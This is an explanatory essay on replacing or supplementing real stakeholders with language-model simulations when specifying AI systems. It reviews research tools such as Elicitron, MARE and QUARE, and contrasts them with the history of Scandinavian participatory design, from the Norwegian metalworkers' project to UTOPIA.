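# Simulated stakeholders in specifying AI systems: what is lost when they replace real people

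## What is a simulated stakeholder, and what does it replace?

A simulated stakeholder is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a user, patient, worker or citizen would. Vendors sell these models as "synthetic users". Software teams use them to decide what a system should do when they lack the time, money or permission to ask the people concerned, or when they want a quicker answer. There is already a lot of research on the practice. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 articles on AI-made user profiles alone.

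A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, pays for it or feels its effects, including people who never touch it. Glinz and Wieringa (2007), in *Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering*, trace the word's use in software work to the 1990s, when "client", "customer" and "user" seemed too narrow. Their list includes end users, regulators and "negative stakeholders", the people a system harms. IEEE, the engineers' association, gives the example of a community that lives with a facility's emissions. Glinz and Wieringa advise teams to rank stakeholder roles by the risk of ignoring them, mostly meaning the risk to the project. They call a role critical if neglecting it could kill the project or leave the system useless. People who are harmed by the system but can't harm the project can therefore end up near the bottom of the ranking, and a team might well simulate them rather than find real ones.

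The team wants requirements from stakeholders. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or of a limit it must respect. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) separates three senses of the word: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a property that the system shall have, and the document that records either one. A language model can produce the document in seconds, even if nobody has perceived the need it describes.

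Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders need, through interviews, observation, workshops or prototypes. Glinz's definition also allows reconstructing or even creating requirements, and the glossary counts documents and existing systems as sources, so a requirement can be legitimate even if no interviewee stated it. The more useful test is adequacy, which Glinz defines as the degree to which a requirement expresses what stakeholders truly want and have agreed on. It is hard to see how a team could check adequacy without the stakeholders.

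Design teams used stand-ins for absent users long before language models. One kind is the persona, a short profile of an invented person. *From Generation to Simulation* (Kocaballi, Prpa and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the software designer Alan Cooper in 1999 and describes a typical persona as a single page of demographics, goals and frustrations, often with a photograph. Teams often filed these pages away and forgot them. A language model given the same page can answer questions as that person. Nobody mistook the written page for a conversation with a customer, but Kocaballi and colleagues see a temptation to let simulated engagement replace the real kind when the persona can respond.

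The basic technique is simple, though teams elaborate on it in many ways. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes it as priming a model with a description of a person and treating the output as a proxy for that person's decisions, usually over many runs to build a sample. Researchers call the match between this output and real-world data "algorithmic fidelity".

In an invented example, a hospital is building a chat assistant, and its developers must decide who may learn what about a patient's mental health, a question *PrivacySIM* (2026) also uses as its illustration. They prompt a model: "You are 46 and in treatment for depression, and you worry about who sees your records. The hospital's assistant offers to keep your family informed. What should it do, and what should it never do?" The model's reply is that relatives may be told appointment times, but nothing about the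 diagnosis unless the patient has agreed. An analyst turns this into a requirement: "The assistant shall not disclose a mental-health diagnosis to a relative without the patient's explicit consent."

That is a sensible requirement, and many real patients would probably agree to it, but it might not be the one they would have raised themselves. A patient who shares a phone with her husband, for example, might have started with the reminders that light up its screen.

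### Why an AI system needs a different kind of specification

In ordinary software, programmers write out the behaviour, and a case nobody thought of often shows up as an error or a missing function. A system built on a language model gets its behaviour from training and prompts, and it will produce some response to almost anything. Its specification, meaning everything that defines what the system should do, therefore includes the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation), rules of behaviour, the criteria for rewarding one answer over another in training, and the acceptance tests a release has to pass, as well as a list of requirements.

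OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example of behaviour rules at this scale. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". The company trains its models towards these rules but concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. In tests OpenAI built from the rules, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

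Unwritten rules are a different problem. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In their example, a developer's prompt for a trip advisor covers the task, the tone and a ban on handling bookings, but not visas or the weather. When asked for a week in China in July, the model still produces an itinerary, but whether it mentions the visa depends on the default behaviour it learned in training.

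Those defaults are often good. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, built prompts that each stated only some of them, and measured how often the output met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7%) and worst on conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning that applies only in certain weather. Across model updates, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, between two versions of GPT-4o released a few months apart, output became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, even though the prompt hadn't changed.

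These figures come from models dating from 2024 and early 2025. The stronger models guessed more of the requirements, so current defaults probably cover more of them. The 60 requirements came from existing prompts, a model's brainstorming and a model's reading of faulty outputs. Three human annotators then picked out the important ones, but nobody interviewed travellers. The experiment therefore does not show how well defaults serve needs that neither a developer nor a model would think to list, which are the needs that elicitation is meant to find.

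Stating every requirement does not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as more of them were added to a prompt. Someone therefore has to choose which requirements to state, and to do that they must know what matters to whom. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of an agent (a program in which a model selects and carries out actions) that summarises code. An instruction to be concise does not specify whether the reader wants implementation details or help with maintenance. Only 26 of the 355 papers in their survey deal with requirements, while 215 deal with testing.

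### Replacing, supplementing, rehearsing

The hospital's developers could use their simulated patient in three different ways, and people who argue about the practice often misunderstand each other because each side has a different use in mind.

They could use it to replace patients, so that no patient has a say before the assistant goes live. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) call such plans "substitution proposals", in which a model takes over a role that a human participant normally plays. They examined thirteen papers or technical reports and three commercial products, covering psychology, survey research, product design and AI development. Speed or scale was a stated benefit in fourteen of the sixteen, lower cost in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting participants from harm in six, for example in experiments on what to say to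 someone who is suicidal. Ten favoured substitution with few or no reservations, and one was mainly critical.

Agnew and colleagues, who oppose substitution, grant that money is a real constraint and that cheap simulated participants would most help researchers outside large companies. They object that people take part in development partly to have some influence over it, and that a more accurate model does not restore that influence.

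Supplementing looks similar to replacement from day to day, but real people stay in the process. *PrivacySIM* describes a practitioner who tests the healthcare assistant against a simulated user worried about data sharing, and leaves the more expensive and more accurate human studies until closer to deployment. Kocaballi and colleagues likewise want AI personas to serve "as a complement, not a replacement". What the project plan calls the method matters less than whether a real patient's answer can still overturn the model's. If the human study comes too late to change anything, or somebody cuts it from the budget because the simulated patients seemed happy, simulation has replaced real patients even though nobody decided that it should.

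A team that uses a simulated stakeholder for rehearsal practises on the model to get better at talking to people, and keeps the model's answers out of the specification. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (Binkhonain and Alharbi, 2026) reports a trial of this with 69 students on a requirements course. Some students interviewed non-technical faculty members who played the stakeholder. Others interviewed a language model that looked up relevant material before each reply (retrieval-augmented generation), which was meant to curb invented and inconsistent answers. Students found the humans more realistic and engaging, but the groups that practised on the model asked better questions and identified the system's features more completely.

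That is decent evidence that a model can work as a training aid. It has no bearing on whether a model can replace a real stakeholder, because the humans in the comparison were acting too.

### Playing a stakeholder and interviewing one

Language models are also used to interview stakeholders. When a model interviews a patient, the answers still come from someone who will live with the result, whereas a model that plays the patient generates the answers itself. Both uses go under headings like "AI for requirements elicitation", so readers can mistake a success in one for evidence about the other.

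Yuma, a tool that Ge and colleagues describe in their survey, interviews the person who has asked for an AI agent about goals, functions and constraints, and drafts a specification from the replies. In the demonstration, the user wanted an assistant for literature reviews, and the dialogue settled what counted as a relevant paper and whether the agent should screen papers by itself or only help. The user inspected the proposed design before the tool built anything. Yuma's weakness is that it interviews only the person who requested the agent. In another project in the same survey, researchers interviewed six employees in different roles about a planned chatbot for personnel questions. The employees' worry about unreliable answers led to a requirement that the chatbot cite its sources and decline to answer when it has none.

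Other tools help turn what stakeholders say into a requirements document. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) proposes using a model to help people refine their needs into user stories (short statements of what a user wants from a system), which they can check immediately. The tool in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) extracts stated requirements from interview transcripts, then infers others from people's descriptions of tedious or inefficient work. Domain experts judged that, on average, 75% of the inferred requirements could usefully automate something or save time.

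This kind of inference starts to blur the boundary because the model adds things that no interviewee asked for. But it still starts from the words of real people, and experts can reject its suggestions. A model that plays the stakeholder offers neither safeguard unless a team adds it. The conference abstract for *Is That Really You?* (2026) reports that requirements engineers widely use prompts that have a model emulate a stakeholder or expert, but that evidence that models truly follow those personas remains scarce.

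### What people bring besides answers

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the simulated patient gave the same answers a real one would. Three things would still be missing.

Voice is a person's chance to give their own account in their own terms and have it heard. For example, a patient exercises it when she tells developers that they have asked the wrong question.

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put into words, or cannot. An experienced nurse may sense from how a patient picks up the phone that something is wrong, and would never think to mention this in an interview.

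Power is a person's ability to set the agenda, refuse, bargain or get a decision changed. Agnew and colleagues say that taking part comes with rights, including the rights to withhold data, opt out, voice discontent and resist. They argue that replacing participants with simulated ones takes such powers away from them.

Meeting real people does not guarantee any of this. Agnew and colleagues themselves complain that much participation is shallow, and that being involved in a process is different from having a voice in it or power over it. Participatory design, a Scandinavian tradition in which future users share in decisions about a system, developed from that distinction. A hurried interview with a patient whose comments nobody reads may give her little more than a simulation would.

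Getting stakeholders wrong can lead to misalignment, which means that an AI system acts on aims or criteria that differ from what the people it serves or affects want or need. People often use the word for a model that pursues goals its developers never intended, but it also covers a model that does exactly what its developers asked. For example, the hospital's assistant could keep every diagnosis secret and pass all its acceptance tests, but still send the reminder about a psychiatric appointment to a phone that the whole family reads.

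## How are simulated stakeholders built and used to write requirements?

The hospital's developers wrote one prompt for one patient. Research systems automate the whole step, using software to invent the stakeholders, interview them and turn their answers into requirements. In *Elicitron*, Ataei, Cheong and colleagues (2024) described an early system of this kind, which they built at the research arm of Autodesk, a design-software company. They tried it on tents rather than an AI system, but the method would work for any product that a model can describe somebody using.

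### Elicitron, step by step

Elicitron first has a language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the experiments) invent users, each with a name, a description and a stated reason for being included. Ataei and colleagues found that users are much more varied when the program asks for all twenty in a single request instead of sending twenty separate ones, because the model then has the earlier users in its context and avoids repeating them.

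To measure the difference, the researchers turned each description and interview answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They calculated how much space each set of twenty points enclosed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single request averaged 0.87 and the separate requests 0.27. Generating users separately and keeping one from each cluster of similar users raised the figure only to 0.36. Only the single request produced users from military, humanitarian or field research work.

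Next, the program prompts the model to imagine, or in the paper's term "hallucinate", each user handling the product. The model records every step as an action, an observation and a challenge. For a user labelled "Elderly with arthritis", the first action is trying to grasp the zip at the tent's entrance. The observation is that the zip is too small and lacks grip, and the challenge is struggling to open and close the tent. Further steps cover the poles, the stakes and packing up.

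In the interview that follows, each simulated user answers one open question about the ideal tent and eleven about particular aspects such as weight, cost and setup. The program includes the imagined experience and the earlier answers in each new prompt to make the replies less generic. The simulated user with arthritis asks for large zips, poles that click together and stakes that twist into the ground.

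Finally, the model picks out latent needs, which users have not articulated and designers do not expect. In practice, a need counted as latent only if it implied a significant design change outside the eleven aspects or offered an innovative insight into the product or its use. Ataei and colleagues tested this step on 40 statements that human raters had already labelled. They measured accuracy with F1, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms and lower otherwise. The model scored 0.76 unaided, and 0.95 when the prompt included the definition and an instruction to reason step by step.

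In the main result, each interview yielded an average of 8.8 latent needs when the model chose the users freely, 9.9 when a prompt steered it towards atypical users, and 10.9 when the researchers wrote the list of users. All three figures were higher than those from a 2007 study in which Lin and Seepersad interviewed 20 people about tents. The simulated interviews cost about $2.40 in total.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The 2007 study reported no measure of variation, so Ataei and colleagues could not test whether the difference was statistically significant. They had also reworded the interview questions to ask the model explicitly for "innovative insights", and an innovative insight was one of the two criteria for counting a need as latent. Lin and Seepersad had interviewed ordinary people under simulated difficulties, such as a blindfold for poor sight or oven mittens for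 clumsy hands. Neither study deliberately included anyone who really has arthritis or poor sight.

Two human raters labelled the needs in the main experiment, but no camper judged them. One idea for a visually impaired camper was a tent floor that slopes gently towards the door and has a path she can feel. The idea is ingenious, but nobody asked a visually impaired camper whether she would want to sleep on a sloping floor. Elicitron leaves the designer to decide which needs matter most.

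### Agents that write the whole document

*MARE* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond Elicitron's list of needs and automates the full specification. It divides the work among five agents, each a language model with its own role prompt. The stakeholder agent, "Alice", produces user stories and answers questions from the interviewer, "Bob". The other three draw up a model of the system, check it and write the document. A human supplies a rough idea of the system at the start and can give feedback.

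Alice's profile consists only of her name, the description "an experienced requirement stakeholder" and the goal of expressing stakeholders' needs. It doesn't give her a job, circumstances or a reason to dislike the planned system.

Three master's students scored specifications for nine systems, including a cash machine and a library, on a scale from 0 to 2. Completeness averaged 0.98. Correctness averaged about 1.7, although the paper's summary row lists 1.92, which is higher than any single system's score. The students thought the individual sections contained too little information. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to shorten long texts. Another reason may be that simulated stakeholders have no particular life experience to draw on.

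*iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later system from an overlapping team, gives the simulated user more detail. Its end-user agent has a role, such as sales clerk or warehouse supervisor, with daily tasks and typical frustrations. The agent draws on a store of business rules, recurring complaints and expectations about matters such as speed and privacy. The prompt can also give it an urgent or annoyed tone. A separate agent answers on behalf of the people who will install and run the software.

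iReDev also has a place for real people. The process pauses after each main document so that requirements engineers and clients can correct it. That is a real safeguard, but the client who commissions a warehouse system is not the supervisor who will use it, and the design has no pause for the supervisor. The published results also come from runs without the human check. The test inputs were ten short requests along the lines of "I need a shopping website." The first author wrote the reference documents for scoring the output, and an outside practitioner reviewed them.

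iReDev's requirements were more varied than Elicitron's, scoring 0.47 against 0.32 on the measure of enclosed space. Jin and colleagues concede that a highly diverse list may still miss the needs that matter. This is also true of Elicitron's first experiment, and we need a different kind of evidence to judge how well such lists match what real people ask for.

### Agents that negotiate

Real stakeholders disagree, and a document that merges their wishes can hide the disagreement. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, tried to expose such conflicts by having five agents argue. Each agent represents a quality that people care about rather than a person. The five qualities are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability, trustworthiness and responsibility. All five agents use the same model, GPT-4o mini, with different prompts.

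Their worked example is a self-driving car that has to combine data from several sensors. The safety agent allows 500 milliseconds, to leave time to check for faults, while the efficiency agent requires 30, so that the car can plan its route in real time. After three rounds of proposal and criticism, they agree to use two processes. A fast one finishes within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases. When something looks abnormal, a thorough check of up to 500 milliseconds runs alongside it, while the car keeps planning from the fast result.

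That is a better answer than a simple compromise, but it is not typical. QUARE's agents resolved 25% of the conflicts that the system detected. The software settled the rest with numerical priority weights, which are equal unless the project team changes them. In the same tests, MARE resolved 67%, but Cheng and colleagues point out that QUARE had detected 3.2 times as many conflicts. QUARE also records the unresolved conflicts for a human to review.

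*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, replaces the informal bargaining with rules from formal argumentation theory. Every proposal, criticism and revision becomes an argument, and some arguments attack others. The software accepts an argument only if accepted arguments attack everything that attacks it. In the 500-millisecond example, the efficiency agent's criticism attacks the original proposal, and the revised split design attacks both. If nothing attacks the revision, the software accepts it and rejects the other two.

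This gives an auditor something to inspect. Independent evaluators rated ArgRE's justifications for its decisions at 4.32, against 3.07 for the informal method. The rules establish which argument survived the exchange, but not whether anyone affected would have accepted the outcome, because no party to the negotiation had anything to lose.

In QUARE's evaluation, two people scored a sample of 74 requirements for qualities such as clarity and feasibility, without knowing which system had produced them. They were not speaking as people who would use the systems. Cheng and colleagues also rebuilt iReDev for the comparison because they had no public code for it. To automate the runs, they used language models in place of the engineers and clients who were supposed to review iReDev's documents. They acknowledge that this may not capture the quality of real feedback.

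### Ethics advocates and simulated risk assessors

Most of the systems above were built for software in general. Two others deal specifically with AI systems and the people they might harm.

*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) adds an agent to raise objections. One agent drafts ethics requirements from a description of the system, a second checks their wording, and the "ethics advocate" criticises them until it has no more comments or has responded twice. A fourth agent prints the final list. The advocate represents all the stakeholders. Its prompt tells it to look for ethical issues "related to each stakeholder involved" and lists topics under transparency, fairness and data, but doesn't describe any of the stakeholders.

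Yamani and colleagues tried this on a detector of fake Arabic product reviews and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language into text. For comparison, they interviewed one researcher with experience of each system for 30 to 40 minutes, using a deck of AI ethics cards. The researchers came up with 8 requirements for the review detector and 13 for the sign-language app. The agents' lists covered 7 of the 8 and 7 of the 13, while a single prompt to the same model covered 6 and 8. Both methods covered 14 of the 21 requirements in total, so the advocate did not improve overall coverage.

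The agents did better at adding requirements. They produced 16 relevant ones that neither the interviews nor the single prompt had, such as an incident response plan, while the single prompt produced 5 of its own. But both methods missed a rule that everyone who contributes development data to the sign-language app must sign a consent form.

No deaf user took part in these interviews, so the study measures agreement with a developer. Yamani and colleagues acknowledge that people are still needed. When the agents lack a value, such as an acceptable accuracy gap between groups, the draft can include a marked placeholder for engineers and domain experts to fill in. They also warn that companies could use such tools for "ethics-washing", by which they mean satisfying regulators or marketing departments without involving real stakeholders.

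The second system comes from IBM Research. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) examine how an AI system's risks look to different people. GPT-4o first lists the stakeholders. For a medical assistant that decides whether somebody needs surgery, it listed nine, including surgeons, nurses, patients and family members. The program then simulates each one with only a few words in a template sentence about the system, for example "surgeons using" the assistant, or the assistant "that impacts" patients. A risk-assessment tool uses the sentence to select risks from IBM's catalogue.

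Yadav and colleagues reworded every sentence in six ways and kept a risk only if it appeared for every version that produced any risks. They counted a risk as a conflict if it was on at least one stakeholder's final list but missing from another's. By this measure, stakeholders disagreed about 66% of the risks for a fraud detector, 56% for a self-driving car and 21% for the medical assistant.

These percentages are hard to interpret. A single rewording can remove a risk from a stakeholder's list, so some of the conflicts may come from phrasing rather than from the role. One of the fraud detector's nine stakeholders produced no risks, and the researchers dropped it. No real surgeon or patient checked the lists, and Yadav and colleagues leave real stakeholder feedback to future work. The method seems most useful for reminding the team that a hospital's list of risks should not come only from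 its surgeons.

Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in all of these experiments. A current model would probably write a fuller specification than MARE's and invent more convincing campers. That would not change who checks the result, because the people who design the process decide that.

### Why people do it

Agnew and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace real participants with simulated ones. The proposals had four motives: increasing speed and scale, lowering costs, making data more diverse, and protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues reject substitution but take these motives seriously, and there is a good case for each.

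Speed and scale were the reasons given most often for using simulated stakeholders. A model can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. Bai and colleagues, who train AI systems, add that when developers change the objective, they can get new judgements from a model at once instead of collecting human feedback again. This second advantage matters more because the specification of an AI system changes often. If the hospital's team rewrites a rule on Tuesday, it can have twenty simulated reactions that afternoon, while recruiting twenty patients might take weeks. This helps with small decisions that the team would otherwise settle by guessing.

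Gilardi and colleagues estimated that a language model was about thirty times cheaper than workers on MTurk, a common platform for recruiting participants online. But the best argument is that some teams have no budget for interviews. A small charity in that position will rely on its developers' imagination, and a model that brings up the camper with arthritis is an improvement on a developer who forgets her. A company that could afford the interviews cannot use this argument. The saving also depends on the answers being good enough, and Agnew and colleagues note that the proposals often make their claims about cost conditional on accuracy.

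Some proposals aimed to make data more diverse. Recruitment tends to reach people who are easy to reach, and a small sample will hardly ever contain an elderly migrant who is deaf, but a prompt can describe anyone. Agnew and colleagues accept that this responds to a widely shared ethical concern that research should include marginalised groups. In Elicitron, for example, a steering prompt produced a camper with a physical disability, whom the unsteered model had left out. Using simulated people to work out whom to invite raises few objections, but using them to learn what those people think is much riskier, because the model may portray them wrongly.

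Protecting participants from harm came up least often, but it may be the strongest motive. Agnew and colleagues list several technical weaknesses of language models, including invented facts, out-of-date attitudes and a poor grasp of minority opinions. They conclude that these weaken the other three motives but not this one, because a researcher might reasonably accept worse data to spare people harm. For example, the hospital's team needs to know how its assistant responds to someone in a suicidal crisis, but it would be wrong to test early versions on patients in that state.

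But most elicitation, such as asking a patient which reminders she would like on her phone, puts people at very little risk. Protecting people is therefore a much stronger reason to use simulated users in dangerous tests than to use them as a source of everyday requirements.

### How common is it?

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey of AI for programming, calls the simulation of users by agents "a powerful paradigm" for requirements work. It credits Elicitron with "significantly expanding coverage beyond conventional human-centered elicitation". This is a generous reading of the evidence, which comes from one experiment on tents with a baseline from 2007.

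Use in industry is much harder to measure. Agnew and colleagues reviewed three commercial products, all for marketing or user research, so companies were already selling simulated participants by early 2024. We can't infer much from this about how many teams rely on them. *Is That Really You?* states that requirements engineers widely use such prompts, which is more relevant, but the statement gives no percentage and also covers prompts that emulate experts, which is a different practice.

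Ataei and colleagues left the question of whether Elicitron helps designers to later studies, and Cheng and colleagues still listed larger industrial trials of QUARE as future work in 2026. None of these sources gives the number of companies or projects that have used simulated answers instead of asking people. Informal simulation, such as an analyst asking a chatbot what a patient would want, is probably far more common than any of the multi-agent systems. It needs no special software, and the finished requirements may not show that it happened.

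## What did participatory design learn from working with real users?

Around 1970, Norwegian employers were bringing in computers to plan and control factory work, and the workers had little say in it. One union's response grew into participatory design. The people involved tried several ways of finding out what workers needed and reported which ones failed.

### The metalworkers' project

At its 1970 congress, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union objected to systems in which "humans are treated as a mechanical and programmable production factor". The congress resolved that the union should carry out its own studies if management would not cooperate. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes how Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had co-designed the programming language Simula, then suggested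 that the union apply for public research money. The committee handling the application met on the premises of the engineering employers' organisation, which tried to move the project to researchers it was more comfortable with. The union refused, and work began in January 1971, with four workplaces taking part. In *The Trade Unions*, Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975) called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without employers.

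Under the first, conventional plan, two researchers and two union officials would study a few planning systems, survey the union's goals and turn them into demands, while the local branches acted as reference groups. Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that this failed because the researchers had largely copied the plan from studies done for managers, who already knew what they wanted from a computer. The union had never discussed the subject at length and had no clear goals, so even a perfectly accurate survey of its members would have found little.

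In autumn 1971 the steering committee redefined a "result" as an action by the union that gave its members more influence over computer systems, so reports would count only if they led to such actions. The local branches now chose the topics, and the researchers supported the branches. Groups of workers started from a problem that everyone on the shop floor knew, met at least twice a week for two or three hours, and studied between meetings. By spring 1973 about 120 people had helped produce eight reports.

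Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, list some of what a project at one factory revealed. A new production planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime. Its shop-floor terminals accepted data but gave workers no information, and new computer-controlled machines did not allow programming on the shop floor. Noticing such things requires someone who understands both the software and the work. The workers already knew the work and learned about the software during the project.

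The project also led to agreements on how employers could introduce computers. A tyre factory and its local union branch signed the first in 1974, and a national agreement followed in 1975. It required managers to tell union representatives about decisions, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting them into effect. Workers elected "data shop stewards" to deal with these questions.

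### What happened at the locomotive repair shop

DEMOS, a Swedish project that ran from 1975 to 1979, applied the same approach at four enterprises. Ehn, who took part, writes most about a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the state railway was introducing a planning system called ISA-KLAR.

Management had consulted the workers through project groups, which each included at least one union representative and interviewed repair workers about their jobs. Analysts then divided the answers into small steps and combined them with a database from several large companies. The resulting system issued instructions, for example to fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position and remove a cotter pin. The workers had described their skills to people who were building a system to take decisions away from them, though Ehn does not claim that the interviews got the work wrong.

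After two years the union asked the DEMOS researchers for help, at first only to check the times that the system allotted to each task. In discussion, the two sides agreed that the bigger issue was whether ISA-KLAR would take the skill out of the work. This change of question is easy to lose in a simulation, because a model asked to check timings will probably do only that.

The union set up its own group of 14 people, which reported in June 1977. It found that workers wasted time looking for tools and spare parts, and that draughts and awkward working positions were damaging their health. Meanwhile, the union's representatives in the management groups could discuss technical details, but how the shop would plan its work in future never reached the agenda.

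The union then demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until there was agreement on its design and use, and management accepted. New planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, drew up an alternative in which everyone would learn every task and teams would plan their own work. The repair workers did most of the design, and a technical specialist made only minor adjustments. In 1978 the union also demanded the right to approve design methods. It also demanded money for its own parallel investigation, which the employer would count as part of the cost of any new system.

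The researchers never evaluated the long-term effects. Ehn quotes a 1988 report that credits the union's perspective, the collective agreement and real dialogue with management. But by then the shop had a new managing director who largely shared the union's views, so it is hard to tell how much the method would have achieved without him.

### A right to negotiate, but not to decide

Sweden's codetermination act took effect in January 1977, while the Örebro investigation was under way. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, called the act Sweden's greatest reform since universal suffrage.

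The Government of Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act (1976:580)* (1976) requires an employer with a collective agreement to negotiate with the union before deciding on significant changes to its activities or to working conditions. The union can request talks about other decisions that concern a member. If local talks fail, the central union can negotiate too. Each side must produce any document it relies on in the talks if the other side requests it. The employer must also report regularly on production, finances and personnel policy, and let the union examine the books as far as needed to protect its members.

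The employer still has the final say. LO, the Swedish trade union confederation, concedes in its commentary *Medbestämmandelagen* (2015) that the act gives employees no immediate codetermination. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the employer can carry out any measures it likes, though it may have to pay damages. Ehn adds that the term "major changes" was open to interpretation, and that the duty to inform might not cover early plans for a computer system. Many union members were disappointed with the act.

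There are exceptions. If the parties sign a separate codetermination agreement, the union's interpretation of it applies until they resolve any dispute over it. In certain cases the union can also veto a planned measure by declaring that it is likely to breach the law, a collective agreement or accepted practice in the industry. The Swedish parliament amended that provision in May 2026 through the *Lag om ändring i lagen (1976:580) om medbestämmande i arbetslivet* (2026), in Svensk författningssamling, the official statute book.

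Even the weaker rights gave the union some leverage, because a manager who wanted a new planning system had to meet with people who could ask for the documents and take up his time. Managers who try out a plan on a simulated workforce can end the exchange whenever they like.

### Misunderstanding or conflict of interest?

The researchers behind DEMOS also took a side in a dispute about why people at work disagree. On the harmony view, conflicts in an organisation come from misunderstandings, and good analysis can resolve them. On the conflict view, managers and workers have different interests, which remain even when the two groups understand each other perfectly.

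Sweden had already tried a more harmonious approach. From the late 1960s, employers and unions ran joint experiments in "sociotechnical" design, planning the technology and the organisation of work together. The experiments produced interesting ideas, but the two sides disagreed about putting them into practice. Managers mainly wanted to solve staffing problems and control wages better, while the unions wanted influence. The employers' confederation later ran its own projects, which gave shop-floor groups more independence but left the hierarchy above them unchanged.

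The choice of view affects what a simulation could achieve. If conflict is misunderstanding, an accurate description of what workers want should help to end it, and the source of the description matters less, so a good enough model might be able to supply it. ArgRE, which settles disputes between agents by formal rules of argument, seems to rest on this assumption. If interests differ, an accurate description of the workers' position is only the starting point for bargaining, and somebody still has to insist on that position.

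Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, call the conflict view somewhat oversimplified. They could see little practical difference between the two approaches, because every project inside an organisation had needed some cooperation from management. In *Co-operative Design* (2000), Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall that management opposed the changes to work that Swedish unions suggested in the early 1980s, when the unions were at their strongest. By 2000, they write, the unions were weaker, yet work had moved in the direction the unions had wanted, productivity had risen and top managers strongly supported the change. On this issue at least, the two sides' interests may have been closer than either believed.

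### UTOPIA and the cardboard printer

By 1980 the researchers had found that local bargaining had limited effect if every system on the market suited management. So in UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to about 1985, they tried to design an alternative. They worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, whose members made up newspaper pages and processed images, and whose jobs were threatened by computers. In *Designing Democracy*, the historian Lundin (2011) puts the number of participants at about fifteen, five of them from the union.

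The designers began in the usual way, by interviewing the graphic workers and writing requirements and system descriptions, including diagrams of information flow. This went badly because, according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, the descriptions were too abstract for designers and workers to communicate through them.

Ehn thinks the interviews had a deeper problem. A typographer could name his tools and list the steps of the job. He would pick up the body text with a knife, place it at the bottom of its area on the page, adjust it to a line, and then fetch the headline. All of this was true, but it didn't tell the designers how to handle the knife or what makes a page look balanced. Typographers had learned these things by making up pages and seeing good and bad examples, and to explain them they had to show them. (Whether a model can supply such tacit knowledge is a question for a later section.)

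The designers and workers made progress when they visited other workplaces and trade shows together, spent much more time learning about each other's work, and began to build mock-ups. They made mice out of wood and menus out of paper, and pasted sequences of slides on the walls to show what a screen would display. As a typographer made up a page with this equipment, he could tell the designers that the screen needed to be big enough for a full spread and show them what he meant by cropping a picture. He could also notice that one version of the design let him produce a well-balanced page and another didn't.

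The best-known mock-up was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could work out how they would use a modern version. They would hardly have requested a laser printer if an interviewer had asked what they needed. The idea came from the designers, and the typographers could judge it because they knew what a proof was for.

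Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, sees a paradox in all these props, since designers had turned to participation to get away from indirect representation. The paradox is real, but the UTOPIA team simulated only the machine, and real workers tried it. When the stakeholder is simulated, no real person tries the product, even if the product itself is real, so nobody can discover through use that the screen is too small.

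The UTOPIA designers eventually wrote requirements, and a state-owned company, Liber, built a pilot system called TIPS based largely on them. Accounts differ on whether newspapers used it. Ehn reports trials at several newspapers, and Bødker and colleagues describe a pilot of the image system in real production at the Stockholm daily *Aftonbladet*. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, however, state that the application was "never taken into use". Most likely, newspapers tried parts of it but never got a finished product. Liber ran short of money and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing.

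Lundin reports that the UTOPIA project also published its specifications in 1983 as a guide to what workers should demand of new technology, and that unions used them in bargaining. He cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent in Sweden than in the English-speaking countries. Swedish unions were strong regardless of UTOPIA, so the project deserves little credit for that. Its main legacy was its methods. Mock-ups and early prototypes spread through the software industry, although Bødker and colleagues complain that most developers pay them "at least lip service" but often skip them when time is short.

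### Three reasons to involve users

Bjerknes and Bratteteig credit Bjørn-Andersen and Hedberg (1977) with three reasons for letting users take part in design. Participation improves the knowledge on which a system is built. It helps people form realistic expectations and reduces resistance to change. It also makes the workplace more democratic by giving people a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work.

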